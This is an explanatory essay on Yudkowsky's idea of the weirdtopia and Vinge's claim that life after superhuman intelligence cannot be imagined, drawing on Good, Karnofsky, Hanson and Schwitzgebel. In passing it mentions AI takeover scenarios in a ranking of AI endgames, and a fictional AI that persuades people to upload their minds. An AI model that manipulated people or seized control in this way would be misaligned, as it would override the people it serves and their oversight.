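# Weirdtopia, and Vinge's claim that life after superhuman intelligence cannot be imagined

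## Two ideas about the far future and where they came from

A weirdtopia is an imagined society that offends or bewilders the people imagining it but is not bad. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, coined the word in January 2009 in a series of essays about what a good future would contain. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had by then been arguing for over twenty-five years that once technology produces minds greater than the human mind, people living now have no working model of what comes next. Yudkowsky's idea implies that a person who saw a very good future might recoil from it, while Vinge's more drastic claim implies that nobody could describe that future beforehand.

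Both ideas belong to a long tradition of describing imaginary societies. Thomas More named the tradition in 1516 with *Utopia*, a book about a fictional island republic. The title puns on the Greek compounds *ou-topos*, "no place", and *eu-topos*, "good place", which sound the same in English. Today a utopia is an imagined society that its author presents as ideal, and a dystopia (from the Greek prefix for "bad") is one that its author presents as terrible, though the author can be mistaken about either. The spelling *eutopia* is still used, but for a future that really is good, whether or not it would look good to us.

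### The story Vinge could not write

In 1962, in his last year of high school, Vinge wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. He recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that he described the plot at length to his younger sister, who found it dull except for a preliminary experiment on a chimpanzee. So he decided to write the chimpanzee story first and the one he considered important, with the human hero, afterwards.

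John W. Campbell, who edited the magazine *Analog*, bought the chimpanzee story, "Bookworm, Run!" In it, a military laboratory connects a chimpanzee called Norman to an advanced computer, and a link between that computer and the archive of every American government secret is left open by accident. In under six hours Norman escapes the most secure post in the country, eludes a large armed force and works out that a Soviet spy ring is operating nearby. The general who recaptures him, mostly by luck, wants to suppress the technique, because nobody can outthink something that is by definition smarter. Then he learns that the Soviets have connected a dog to a computer and that one of their leaders plans to be next. The story ends with the general concluding that he must act first and that the world will soon be unimaginably different.

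It stops just where the important story would have begun. Vinge never wrote that story, though he once tried something similar. Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge learned from this to keep superhuman characters offstage, or to write about them as children or in disguise. He also drew a broader lesson. Extrapolating technology in a straight line had led him to a future he could not imagine, and he thought every writer who imagines minds greater than ours must reach the same point. He wrote that Mark Twain could predict television, but a dog never could.

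But Campbell was judging fiction, and a novelist has to imagine more than a forecaster does. The novelist has to supply the superhuman character's actual decisions and sentences, and a novelist who could invent them all would be as clever as the character. A forecaster can sometimes manage with much less. A weak chess player, for example, can correctly expect a grandmaster to win without predicting the moves. In his recollection, Vinge goes from the writer's difficulty to a world "beyond our understanding" within a single paragraph, and that step needs more argument than he gives it there.

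### From von Neumann to the NASA paper

Vinge acknowledged that he was not the first to suspect a break of this kind. One forerunner was John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing. After von Neumann died in 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memoir of him, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). It mentions a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could not go on living as they had. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, so that the usual rules give no answer.

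Ulam's sentence does not mention thinking machines. Vinge noticed this and took von Neumann to mean ordinary progress, whereas for Vinge the essential thing was creating something smarter than humans. In the remark just before it in the memoir, von Neumann feared that civilization might stop valuing abstract science, because humanity's interests may change and "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". He could describe such a future but disliked it. His worry was about values, which puts the remark closer to Yudkowsky's subject than to Vinge's.

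The mechanism came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) outlined how an "explosion" would occur once people designed a machine good enough to design a better one. Good thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and he wanted people to give them the aim of serving human beings.

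In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

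Good believed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, though nobody did. He declined to guess what principles the machines that followed the first would use, but he evidently saw no contradiction between this uncertainty and urging people to build the first one.

Vinge put these pieces together on a scientific panel in 1982, where, by his own account, he first used the phrase "technological singularity". The earliest printed use listed in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*, under *Singularity*, is from a short piece he wrote for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. There he compared the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. He concluded that a science fiction author who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear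 war in between, because without a setback of that size the world would no longer be intelligible to the reader.

Ten years later NASA invited him to speak at a symposium near Cleveland, Ohio. According to NASA's catalogue entry for *Vision 21* (1993), the organisers wanted to stimulate thinking about the sciences that people would need to explore and develop space over the next thousand years. Vinge's paper, "The Coming Technological Singularity", published in the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), predicts in its abstract that the human era will end in little more than thirty years. It lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Any of these, he argued, would begin the kind of runaway Good had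 described, and at that point our models would fail. Vinge, who as a boy had wanted interstellar empires from science fiction, reported that its writers now felt "an opaque wall across the future", and that even interplanetary empires lay beyond it.

Vinge was not consistent about how much could be known about life after superhuman intelligence. In a 1995 *Wired* interview that Elon University has on file, he called things beyond that point "completely unknowable". Looking back in 2001, he told the magazine *Locus* that the future would be "in some sense unknowable". The second phrase is much weaker, and it leaves room for an argument about what people should hope for.

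### Fun Theory

Vinge began that argument himself. In the slightly changed text that *Whole Earth Review* published in the winter of 1993, he supposes that people could tailor the Singularity to their most extravagant hopes, including immortality, and finds even this case philosophically intimidating. After a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop, while one that did grow might feel little kinship with the person it had once been.

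Yudkowsky took up the same question at length in the Fun Theory essays, which he published on a blog. He had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), whose original name included Vinge's word "Singularity". "Eutopia is Scary" came out on 12 January 2009, followed by an overview of the series on 25 January and "31 Laws of Fun" a day later. Yudkowsky wanted to know what would make a very long and very powerful life worth living, whether people leading such lives would run out of things worth doing, and how a world without hardship could still contain challenge. These questions mattered to his work on how to give a superhuman machine good goals, which requires some idea of what a good outcome contains.

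Yudkowsky (2009) introduced the weirdtopia in *Building Weirdtopia*, one essay in the series. He observed that utopias and dystopias both confirm the moral sensibilities a reader started with, and he proposed a writing exercise to avoid this. The reader writes down a utopia, a dystopia and then a weirdtopia, which is neither. Yudkowsky worked through one example, then gave a utopia and a dystopia under five further headings (economic, sexual, governmental, technological and cognitive). He left those weirdtopias for his readers to fill in, and many did so in the comments.

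Campbell had told Vinge that nobody could write a story about superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky asked his readers for something different when he invited them to imagine weirdtopias. A commenter who can describe a weirdtopia in three lines has imagined it, so it cannot be the kind of future that Vinge thought was beyond imagination. Inventing one is at most practice in not mistaking the unfamiliar for the bad.

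### Predicting, judging and planning

The two ideas are easy to confuse because both end in a future that people now cannot make sense of. Vinge's claim is about whether anyone can predict what will happen after superhuman intelligence exists. Yudkowsky's exercise is about whether anyone can judge, from a description of a future society, if it is a good one. A third question is whether people can plan for the future by doing something now that makes a good outcome more likely. Ordinary family life suggests that judgement and planning may be possible even if prediction is not.

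The parents of a newborn daughter cannot predict her trade, her friends or the country she will live in, and some of the jobs open to her at thirty may not exist yet. They still vaccinate her, teach her to read and save money for her, because these things help in nearly every life she might lead. Suppose that at twenty she tells her parents, who have never believed in God, that she is entering an enclosed convent. They can now predict where she will be in ten years and roughly what her daily routine will be. But they may have no idea, however dismayed they are, whether she has chosen a good life or is making a terrible mistake.

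The parents do have advantages that people facing superhuman intelligence would lack. They have seen many other lives, and their daughter has the same kind of mind as they do. Without those advantages, all three abilities might fail together. But that would need a separate argument, because the failure of one doesn't by itself mean the others fail.

Vinge seems to have agreed. In the paper where he argued that our models would stop working, he still called some outcomes bad, including human extinction, and wrote that people have the freedom to establish initial conditions, even if they may not know which nudge is the right one. In *Technological Singularity*, a later printing of the essay with comments he added in 2003, Vinge (1993) considers a transition lasting a few hundred hours very hard to plan for, and one lasting decades, or more than a century, much more manageable. Superhuman minds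 arrive in both cases, so the difference must be how much time people have to experiment and correct themselves along the way.

In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave dates because he knew that enthusiasts had been promising intelligent machines for thirty years. In 2003 he still thought the range reasonable, and a little over four years of it remain. AI companies now use their own models to write software and to help with research on the next models. This is a partial version of the loop that Good described, with people still directing the work. Sceptics doubt that AI will come to do this work without people. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, argues that large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, will not lead to human-level intelligence. In his 2003 comments, Vinge thought the strongest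 objection was that people might build hardware as powerful as a brain and still not manage to organise its parts into anything superhuman.

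## What makes a society a weirdtopia

A weirdtopia does not need a superhuman mind. The only one Yudkowsky worked out himself is about how ordinary people learn science. He complains that the older genres, utopia and dystopia, both confirm what readers already believe. A libertarian would think "I was right all along" after reading about a society where nobody starts violence and anybody can start a business, or about one where the government meddles in everything, even though he would like to live in the first and hate to live in the second.

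### Secret science

*Building Weirdtopia* describes a utopia of science in which most people have the equivalent of an undergraduate degree and everyone reads good popular science books. Everyone over nine understands evolution and Newtonian physics, and the public adores great scientists like rock stars. In the dystopia, people think science is boring and possibly treasonous, public debate favours religion or crackpot theories, and the state bans stem-cell research.

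In the weirdtopia, people keep science secret so as not to spoil the surprises, though many pursue it intensely in private. Groups that do research together put newcomers through fearsome initiation rituals, because people don't feel they have learned a secret of the universe unless they had to endure something to learn it. Two strangers who meet may each know only very basic science, yet each has done revolutionary work in it that they cannot discuss with the other.

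The secrecy preserves the chance to make discoveries, because a child who learns the law of gravity from a good book can never discover it afterwards. If making a discovery is among the best things that can happen to a person, a society where everyone gets to make Newton's discovery has something the utopia lacks.

One commenter objected that, for him, finding knowledge was about sharing it later. Another imagined spending months on discovering something like gravity and then never being able to tell anyone. (A reply suggested finding the "Newtonian Conspiracy", a group of others who already knew.) A third pointed out that online games already have hidden rules that players find out by experiment, and asked why anyone would hide real physics when people could invent new rules that are more fun to learn. The third objection is the most damaging, because invented rules would give people the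 pleasure of discovery without anyone concealing a medicine. Yudkowsky's sketch does not explain how doctors and engineers would manage if researchers never published. It is easiest to accept for a society that already has all the medicine it needs.

How good a weirdtopia has to be depends on why someone is writing it. Yudkowsky accepted anything nonobvious for science fiction, where originality is a legitimate goal. For Fun Theory, he required the society to be at least arguably better than the utopia it is compared with. He thought this standard was harder to meet and more likely to lead somewhere interesting.

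Yudkowsky added two disclaimers. The first is that some of our moral sensibilities are correct, and it is sometimes better to be right than to be new. Others are what he calls cached thoughts, conclusions stored long ago and now repeated without checking. He reported that trying to invent a world outside his own sensibilities had done him good. The second disclaimer is that the method is not universal, because some interesting ideas don't fit its pattern and some ideas that fit it are bad.

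### A definition

Yudkowsky did not specify who has to find the society strange, or who decides that it isn't bad. An exact definition has to name both. A society S is a weirdtopia for an observer O, at a time t and by a standard of value V, if

1. an accurate description of S would offend or bewilder O, given the moral views that O holds at t; and
2. S is not bad by V.

Fun Theory needs a stronger sense, which adds a third condition:

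3. S is arguably better by V than the utopia that O would have written at t.

Whether a society counts as a weirdtopia depends on the observer, because people have different sensibilities. In Yudkowsky's sexual utopia, there is no jealousy, everyone is bisexual, and sex in public is no more remarkable than eating in public. One reader replied that this already seemed like a weirdtopia. Another proposed, as a weirdtopia, a world that has eliminated the sex drive, where sex survives as a hobby with a reputation somewhere between those of juggling and Civil War re-enactment. Someone answered that this didn't seem weird, just efficient. None of them misunderstood the word. Yudkowsky himself said that his utopias followed the sensibilities he had before he did the exercise.

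Whether a society is a weirdtopia for someone can change over time, because the exercise of inventing one can change her views. Suppose a writer invents a society that appals her, works out the case for it and is slowly persuaded. The society has then become a utopia for her, and she would need to invent another weirdtopia to continue the exercise.

V is the hardest of the variables to fix. It can't be O's first reaction, because then any society that offended O would be bad and couldn't qualify. The residents' opinion is too easy to satisfy. One reader proposed a world in which everybody has become "orgasmium" (matter arranged to feel pleasure and do nothing else) and, strangely, nobody there thinks it all that horrible. Another replied that this follows from the definition of orgasmium.

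Appealing to a wiser authority doesn't help either. In one reader's economic weirdtopia, an AI called FAIth determines that the love of money is the root of about 75% of evil, so everyone goes back to barter. People who lack FAIth cannot understand the decision, and those who have it need no explanation. The example is a joke, but an observer who hears only that a superior mind approves of barter cannot tell this world from a badly run one.

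The remaining standard is the judgement O would reach after learning how the society works, hearing the best case on each side and taking time to think. A writer can try to meet this standard in the text. It is fallible, since people sometimes argue themselves into admiring something terrible, and a society that passes may still not be a eutopia.

### The president who never finds out

Government is one of the five subjects for which Yudkowsky left the weirdtopia blank. His utopia forbids anyone to start violence and settles the remaining public questions by well-reasoned debate and a majority vote. In his dystopia, a tyrant or a small clique stays in power through intimidation and corrupted voting machines.

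A reader filled the blank with "double-blind democracy". Each year a lottery picks a new president, who doesn't know they were picked. Officials follow the president around and write down anything that resembles a decree. Decrees that don't violate the constitution take effect only after the year is over, so that the president doesn't find out. Treaties and wars can't wait that long, so a single-chamber legislature handles them.

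The first condition is easy to meet for a citizen of a present-day democracy. She expects rulers to seek office openly, to know when they are making a decision and to answer for it afterwards. She also expects the state not to spy on a blameless person for a year. An Athenian of the fifth century BC would have objected to less of this, because Athens filled most of its public offices by lot, but he too might have objected that nobody told the man.

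Whether this society meets the second condition is arguable. Nobody can campaign for the office, buy it or enjoy it, lobbyists don't know whom to lobby, and the president's opinions are sincere. But a tired remark that somebody ought to ban leaf blowers could become law, even though the person who made it had no advice and didn't know they needed any. A bigger problem is that the officials hold most of the power, because they decide which remarks count as decrees and only they know who the president is. The society is a secret oligarchy if they are dishonest, but if they are honest and the constitution is strong, it is probably not bad and may be better than some existing governments.

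One commenter complained that most of the entries were "random SF Weirdtopias" and not the fun-theoretical kind, but counted double-blind democracy among the few exceptions. That seems generous, because the idea fails the third condition. Choosing a president at random is a remedy for ambition and corruption, and there is little of either in Yudkowsky's governmental utopia, where debate is well reasoned and all sides are heard. Secret science does better, because the argument for it is that popular education takes discovery away from people even when it works perfectly. A society can be arguably better than a utopia only if it provides something the utopia would lack even when everything went to plan.

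### A third category or a second axis

A utopia differs from a dystopia in whether the society is good, while a weirdtopia differs from a utopia in how the society strikes the observer. These are separate properties, which suggests two axes rather than three categories.

The second axis is whether a society is familiar or strange to the observer. It is familiar if the observer's existing views explain why it is good or bad, and strange if they don't. Offence cannot be the second axis because a dystopia also offends its readers, yet it doesn't puzzle them, since their existing views explain what is wrong with it. The two axes give four possibilities.

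| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Everyone over nine understands evolution and Newtonian physics (utopia) | People think science treasonous, and the state bans stem-cell research (dystopia) |
| **Strange** | People hide science so that everyone can discover it (weirdtopia, if the case for it holds up) | A vote counts for more the longer the voter endures an electric shock (no settled name) |

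The shock-voting society also comes from the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. Its citizens think it unfair to give everyone an equal vote regardless of how strongly they feel. Each voter holds down a lever that delivers a growing electric shock, and the longer she holds on, the more votes she casts. The system lasts for several centuries, until a tiny group of people born unable to feel pain takes over. According to a further comment, they can vote heavily on tedious changes to bureaucratic procedure that they don't care about, until the changes add up to a loophole. Most readers will recoil from the shocks, which the voters consent to, and miss the flaw that brings the society down.

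Weirdtopia is one cell of a grid, and the original exercise leaves out the cell beneath dystopia, which holds societies that are both strange and bad. Writers ended up describing such societies anyway. "We have a bunch of weird dystopias", one reader observed. Three columns are enough to get an author unstuck, but someone who uses them to sort possible futures has no column for a strange, bad society and may file it under weirdtopia.

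Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks that descriptions of utopia fail because they sound dull, homogeneous and alien. In *Visualizing Utopia*, he therefore arranged utopias on a single scale by how closely each is anchored to the present. At the conservative end is today's world without cancer or other plainly bad things, such as hunger and racism. At the radical end, everyone is in a state of maximum pleasure all the time.

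He describes two points in between. In the more conservative one, nobody has to work for food or medical care, and people spend their time making and enjoying very ambitious art and games. One work takes its audience through fifty years of a simulated life, including a marriage and its slow collapse, and ends in a bar where a band is playing exactly the right song. Critics review the whole experience as a "song". Jealousy, failure and snobbery still exist. In the more radical version, meditation and similar practices have made nearly everyone much calmer, so people suffer far less when they fail.

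Karnofsky expects no single point to satisfy most readers. He prefers a fifth option, a waiting room with a door to each of the four worlds. People choose a door and a rule for reconsidering, such as returning automatically after ten years. Anyone may also design another world and add a door to it.

His scale measures distance from the present state of the world, whereas strangeness in the grid depends on the observer's moral views, so a society can be far from the present without being strange, or close to it and still strange. Yudkowsky's sexual utopia was very different from life in 2009 but confirmed his existing views. The secret president changes only one institution, yet most people would find it outrageous. Near the conservative end, the two measures tend to agree. In a survey by Karnofsky, no full description of a utopia averaged as much as 4 out of 5, while single properties such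 as "no one goes hungry" scored 4.5 or higher. People agree on things to get rid of, and can agree on a good society as long as it is only the present one without those things.

### Neighbouring terms

Four other terms have similar meanings. One is *An Ambiguous Utopia*, the subtitle of Ursula K. Le Guin's novel *The Dispossessed* (1974). Its anarchists live on a barren moon without property, police or government, and the hero, a physicist, finds that public opinion and jealous colleagues can obstruct him nearly as well as a state could. The ambiguity is about how good the society is. A reader can admire it and see its faults using moral views she already has, without finding it weird.

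"Critical utopia" is the literary scholar Tom Moylan's term, from *Demand the Impossible* (1986), for novels that give up utopia as a blueprint but keep it as a dream, and that show the faults of the good society they describe. One of his examples is Marge Piercy's *Woman on the Edge of Time* (1976). Its heroine, a patient in a New York mental hospital, visits a future village that is still fighting a war and may never come to exist. Machines gestate the village's babies, each child has three mothers, and some of the mothers are men who breastfeed. The heroine is disgusted at first but later wishes her own daughter could grow up there. The village can be a weirdtopia for her while the novel is a critical utopia, because Moylan's term classifies books by how they treat the societies in them.

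The French philosopher Michel Foucault used "heterotopia" in a 1967 lecture for real places, such as cemeteries, that stand apart from the ordinary places around them and reflect or invert those places. The term doesn't imply that a place is good or bad.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, proposed "protopia" for a world that gets slightly better each year, even though its solutions keep causing new problems. A city whose air gets a little cleaner every year would fit, even if it also had to find somewhere to put its old batteries. *A Protopian Vision for the Age of Intelligence*, an essay about life with superhuman AI, prefers Kelly's idea to the "sterile perfection" of utopia. Protopia describes a direction of change, so it can lead to a weirdtopia. Karnofsky makes this point without using either word. He writes that much of the modern world would horrify somebody from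 three hundred years ago, but that a person who lived through the changes one step at a time might feel all right about it.

### Later uses of the word

The word "weirdtopia" is still used mainly on blogs and forums about rationality, AI and the far future. *Weirdtopias in science fiction*, a forum thread from 2010, collected stories that might qualify. Its opening post tentatively listed Frederik Pohl's "Day Million" first. The people in that story love a way of life that would make little sense to a contemporary reader, but perhaps that only makes it a utopia. William Tenn's "Winthrop Was Stubborn" is a better fit, because its time travellers are stuck in a future that the inhabitants find delightful and a modern reader finds weird.

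R. A. Lafferty's stories about a people called the Camiroi show how easily a candidate weirdtopia can fail. The Camiroi allow no more than thirty-nine people at any entertainment, so that citizens don't become mere spectators. A father who turns to specialists twice in five years, for something like simple surgery, loses his citizenship. Schools teach children to read slowly enough to remember everything, and students learn world government by governing a world for three or four months. The schooling also kills a few pupils, so most observers will conclude that the society fails the second condition, however charming the rest is.

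One participant nominated *Walden Two*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's novel about a community run on behavioural science, as weird enough that "quite a few people thought it was a dystopia". Skinner himself thought the community was a good place. Others disagreed about Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash*, which one counted as a weirdtopia and another thought was playing up its odder consequences for comedy. Much of the thread follows Yudkowsky's lenient standard for fiction, though one participant asked the others to add a sentence explaining what was weirdtopian about each work.

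The word appears again in *Ranking the endgames of AI development*, a September 2025 post that uses a tree of yes-or-no questions to sort the possible results of AI development into twelve classes. The questions include whether AI takes over, whether more than half of people would rather be alive than dead, and whether people are better off than in 2025. The top class is "ASI Eutopia" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), where society sets the AI's values and the welfare of animals, and possibly of AIs, also counts. The bottom class is an AI built to maximise human suffering.

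The post predicts that bizarre possibilities like Yudkowsky's will escape sensible categorisation, and adds in a footnote that many non-ideal futures will probably look just as odd. The footnote is right, and it justifies a second axis. The prediction is less convincing, because the questions in the tree are about who holds power and how well people fare, and those can be answered for a strange society too. A society with secret science, for example, could exist under a well-behaved superintelligence or in a world that had decided never to build one, so its strangeness doesn't determine its place in the ranking.

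A comment on the post raised a harder case, the online novella *Friendship Is Optimal*, in which an AI persuades people to move their minds into a simulated world of cartoon ponies. The commenter would put it in the seventh class, an AI takeover with good side effects, but thought it could also go in the classes for tyranny, the death of everyone and lives worse than death. Readers who agree about every event in the story can still place it anywhere from seventh to eleventh because they disagree over V, specifically over whether a mind that has become a pony is a surviving person and what the pony's happiness is worth.

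Other recent maps of the future use different axes. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* plots 26 ways in which humans and AI might coexist by how much control humans keep and how well they fare. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, sorts future worlds by how well each culture preserves itself and how easily people and ideas cross its borders. He hopes for a world of many communities that keep their own character and let people move between them. Most residents of such a world would presumably live near a community that seems like a weirdtopia to them. *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, an essay urging animal activists to plan for radical change from AI, uses "weird" to describe how much will change, not whether the result is good or bad.

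*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (AGI is artificial general intelligence) separates visions that specify a destination from those that specify a "generator", a set of conditions or a process that should produce good outcomes without fixing what they are. Liberal pluralism is a generator, and so is viatopia, the research institute Forethought's word for a society that can still reach a very good future. Yudkowsky's kind of weirdtopia is always a destination, because somebody has to describe it. But a generator could also lead to a weirdtopia that nobody had described, and the people who arrived there would have only their old moral views to start from when judging whether it was good.

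## Does strangeness show whether a society is good or bad?

A visitor's horror at a society may be evidence about the society or only about the visitor. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky argues that even a very good future would horrify a visitor. He imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin from the eighteenth century to the early twenty-first. Franklin would probably agree that life has improved, Yudkowsky writes, yet our time would still amaze, disgust and frighten him. A good future would affect us the same way because it is better, without having any dark hidden flaw.

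### Franklin's visit

Set out as premises, the argument looks like this:

1. Our time would amaze, disgust and frighten Franklin.
2. Our time is better than his.
3. A good future will be to us as our time is to Franklin.
4. Therefore a good future would amaze, disgust and frighten us.

Nobody can check Franklin's reaction, and he would have been an unusually willing visitor. In 1773 he told a French friend that he would like to lie in a cask of Madeira for a century and then wake up to see how America was doing. Yudkowsky's own evidence is about modern people being shocked by the past. He notes that a man may slap a woman in a film from 1950, and that people in the sixteenth century set fire to cats as popular entertainment. He foresees the objection that this only shows how discomforting the past was. The objection has some force, because a cruelty shocks people who have given it up more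 than its absence shocks people who practise it. Someone used to watching cats burn might be only disappointed that a modern fair didn't offer it.

Franklin's contemporaries would probably object more to what we have stopped forbidding. The philosophers Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, count dropping unnecessary moral constraints as one type of progress. The ban on sex before marriage is an obvious candidate. Dropping a constraint looks like decay to someone who still accepts it, so the change can disgust him even if it is an improvement.

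But some of what disgusted Franklin might really be bad. As a young man he gave up meat for a while, partly because he thought catching fish was unprovoked murder, and a modern chicken shed might horrify him more than anything else we could show him. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest in *No Easy Eutopia* that the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing, in which case the world may be no better overall than it was centuries ago. If they are right, the premise that our time is better is false, and Franklin would be right to be disgusted.

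The premise that the relation will repeat rests on a single comparison. It also assumes that "good" and "bad" will still apply to the beings of the future, which Vinge doubted. Buchanan and Powell describe concern for people outside one's own group as a luxury good, widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions, and argue that harsh conditions could erode it again. Yudkowsky doesn't deny this. He is writing only about futures that turn out well, and he expects the others to be "probably just blank". He concludes only that a good future will probably shock someone who arrives all at once, without time to adapt.

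### Progress or drift

Most people today would say that our time is better than Franklin's, but they would be judging it by values they learned in our time. In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel (2025) has a sceptic raise this worry: people who accept the mainstream views of their own time will naturally find those views more correct than earlier ones. Schwitzgebel then compares two theories using a toy model in which a culture's values are 26 numbers between −1 and +1, one for each letter of the alphabet. One society might value racial equality at +0.8 and another at −0.3. On the Random Walk Theory, the numbers change without any overall direction. On the Arc of History Theory, there is a correct set of numbers, and cultures move slowly towards it with some setbacks.

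A random walk in values looks like progress to people at the end of it. The typical distance between a culture's past and present values grows with the square root of the time between them, so the values of 400 years ago will be about twice as far from ours as those of 100 years ago (until values reach the ends of the scale). Anyone who measures goodness by closeness to her own values will therefore see centuries of improvement leading up to herself. Values a century from now will be about as far from hers as those of a century ago, and she would call that change decline. So the Random Walk Theory also predicts a future that will shock us without being any better.

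Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote for the same blog as Yudkowsky when the Fun Theory essays came out, thinks that drift describes the last few centuries well and is dangerous. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he says that old people find out that the world has changed, even in what seemed to be its deepest values. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, which summarises a talk he gave in 2024, he starts from the claim that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and says that the same is true of cultures. He argues that there are now far fewer cultures, so most change happens within them, and that less famine and war means less selection among them. Values keep changing, but the process that used to eliminate harmful changes has weakened. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes Hanson as writing that he feels "betrayed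 and adrift" because he can no longer trust a culture that he loved.

Hanson calls a cultural change harmful if it makes the culture less likely to survive, which isn't the same as making it morally worse. For example, a people that refuses to enslave its neighbours may lose out to one that enslaves them. His argument gives us a reason to stop trusting our values merely because they are ours, but it doesn't show that Franklin's were better.

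In *Most Progress Not In Morals*, Hanson argues that relatively little of humanity's gain came from improving its social norms. This helps Yudkowsky's argument, because our time can then be better than Franklin's even if our morals are no better. In 1736, Franklin's four-year-old son Francis died of smallpox, and Franklin regretted for the rest of his life that he had not inoculated the boy. Smallpox has since been eradicated, and Franklin could see this as an improvement without adopting any modern values.

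Some changes in morals pass the same test, as Franklin's own life suggests. He owned slaves for decades. In 1763 he visited a school for Black children in Philadelphia and wrote afterwards that he had a higher opinion of their natural abilities than ever before. By 1787 he was president of an abolition society. He had believed something false about other people, and correcting it seems to have helped change his mind about how to treat them. He could recognise the change as progress rather than drift by standards he had held all along. His case suggests that evidence can show values have improved, although *Value evolution*, an online essay, claims it never could, because a society that agreed some other values were superior would already hold them.

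But many social changes are not clearly moral improvements. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Narrowing Circle* warns that moral change can look like a trend when some cases are left out. Hospitality may be one of those cases. In Homer, taking in a stranger for the night is a sacred duty, and a Greek visitor might think very badly of a modern city where nobody would consider doing so. Hotels explain why the custom changed, but they don't show that the change is an improvement.

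Schwitzgebel proposes a survey of moral values across many cultures and several centuries. If the Arc of History Theory is true, cultures that reach certain values should tend to keep them, and cultures far from those values should move closer. If values only drift, no value should be hard to leave. The survey would be difficult to do well, and finding values that attract cultures in this way would not prove the theory, since something other than moral truth could explain the attraction. According to *Value evolution*, people adopt moral advances when those in power stand to gain economically. If so, cultures that grew rich in similar ways could converge on the same values whether or not the values were correct.

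### How much people change their minds

In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who approved of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021. Gallup drew a new sample each time, and most of the adults of 1958 had died by 2021, so these two figures alone don't show that individuals changed their minds. But approval rose from 48% to 64% between 1991 and 1997, and deaths and young people reaching adulthood replace only about a tenth of the adult population in six years. Millions of people must have changed their minds, or at least what they were willing to tell a pollster. This strong trend in one direction can't refute the Random Walk Theory, because Schwitzgebel allows that a trend inside one culture may have inertia for decades or even centuries.

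People seem to underestimate such changes in themselves. "The End of History Illusion" (2013), by the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, reported six studies with more than 19,000 participants aged 18 to 68. Some participants reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. The psychologists compared, for example, the change that 18-year-olds predicted with the change that 28-year-olds remembered. At every age, people predicted less change in their personalities, tastes and core values, such as security and achievement, than people ten years older remembered. In another study, participants would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see, this week, the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

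The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg pointed out a flaw in comparing the size of the changes. Suppose a woman thinks she is equally likely to become one point more traditional or one point less. Her best single guess is that she will not change. She will then move by a full point and appear to have underestimated the change, though she made no mistake. People may also exaggerate how different they used to be when they look back. The psychologists checked their results on personality against a separate survey that had tested several thousand Americans twice, about a decade apart, and the remembered changes were close to the real ones. They had no such check for values, which matter most here. The illusion is probably real for personality and plausible for morals.

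If it does hold for morals, someone horrified by a weirdtopia may be wrong about how long the horror will last. In the comments on another of Yudkowsky's essays, in a thread that opens with the question *What is human morals and metamorals?*, one reader insisted that a future could preserve human morals and still horrify him "for as long as I damn well please". Another answered that the idea of a weirdtopia implies a testable prediction that this won't be very long. But people also get used to bad societies, as Franklin's neighbours were used to slavery, so passing this test wouldn't show that a weirdtopia is good.

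### What a shock is worth as evidence

Yudkowsky argues that a good future would shock us, but he warns against concluding that a future is good because it shocks us. He calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying of all non sequiturs. He writes that most possible changes lead towards disorder, and that only a very few discomforts come from things getting better.

Some invented numbers show how little the shock proves. Suppose that 10% of possible futures are good, that 90% of the good ones are strange to us, and that 80% of the bad ones are strange too. Out of 1,000 futures:

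| | Strange | Familiar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Bad** | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| **Total** | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |

Before we learn anything about a future, its chance of being good is 10%. If we learn that it is strange, the chance rises to 90 in 810, or about 11%. In terms of odds, we multiply the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 90/80 and get 1 to 8. The size of this change depends on the ratio of the percentage of good futures that are strange to the percentage of bad futures that are strange. Even if nearly all good futures are strange, we learn almost nothing from a future's strangeness when nearly all bad ones are strange too.

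Familiarity is more informative with these numbers. Only 10 of the 190 familiar futures are good, so learning that a future fits our existing views roughly halves its chance of being good, to 5%. This part of Yudkowsky's argument still holds after the reversal. A forecast that exactly matches what the forecaster always wanted deserves a little extra suspicion, though how much depends entirely on how many bad futures are strange.

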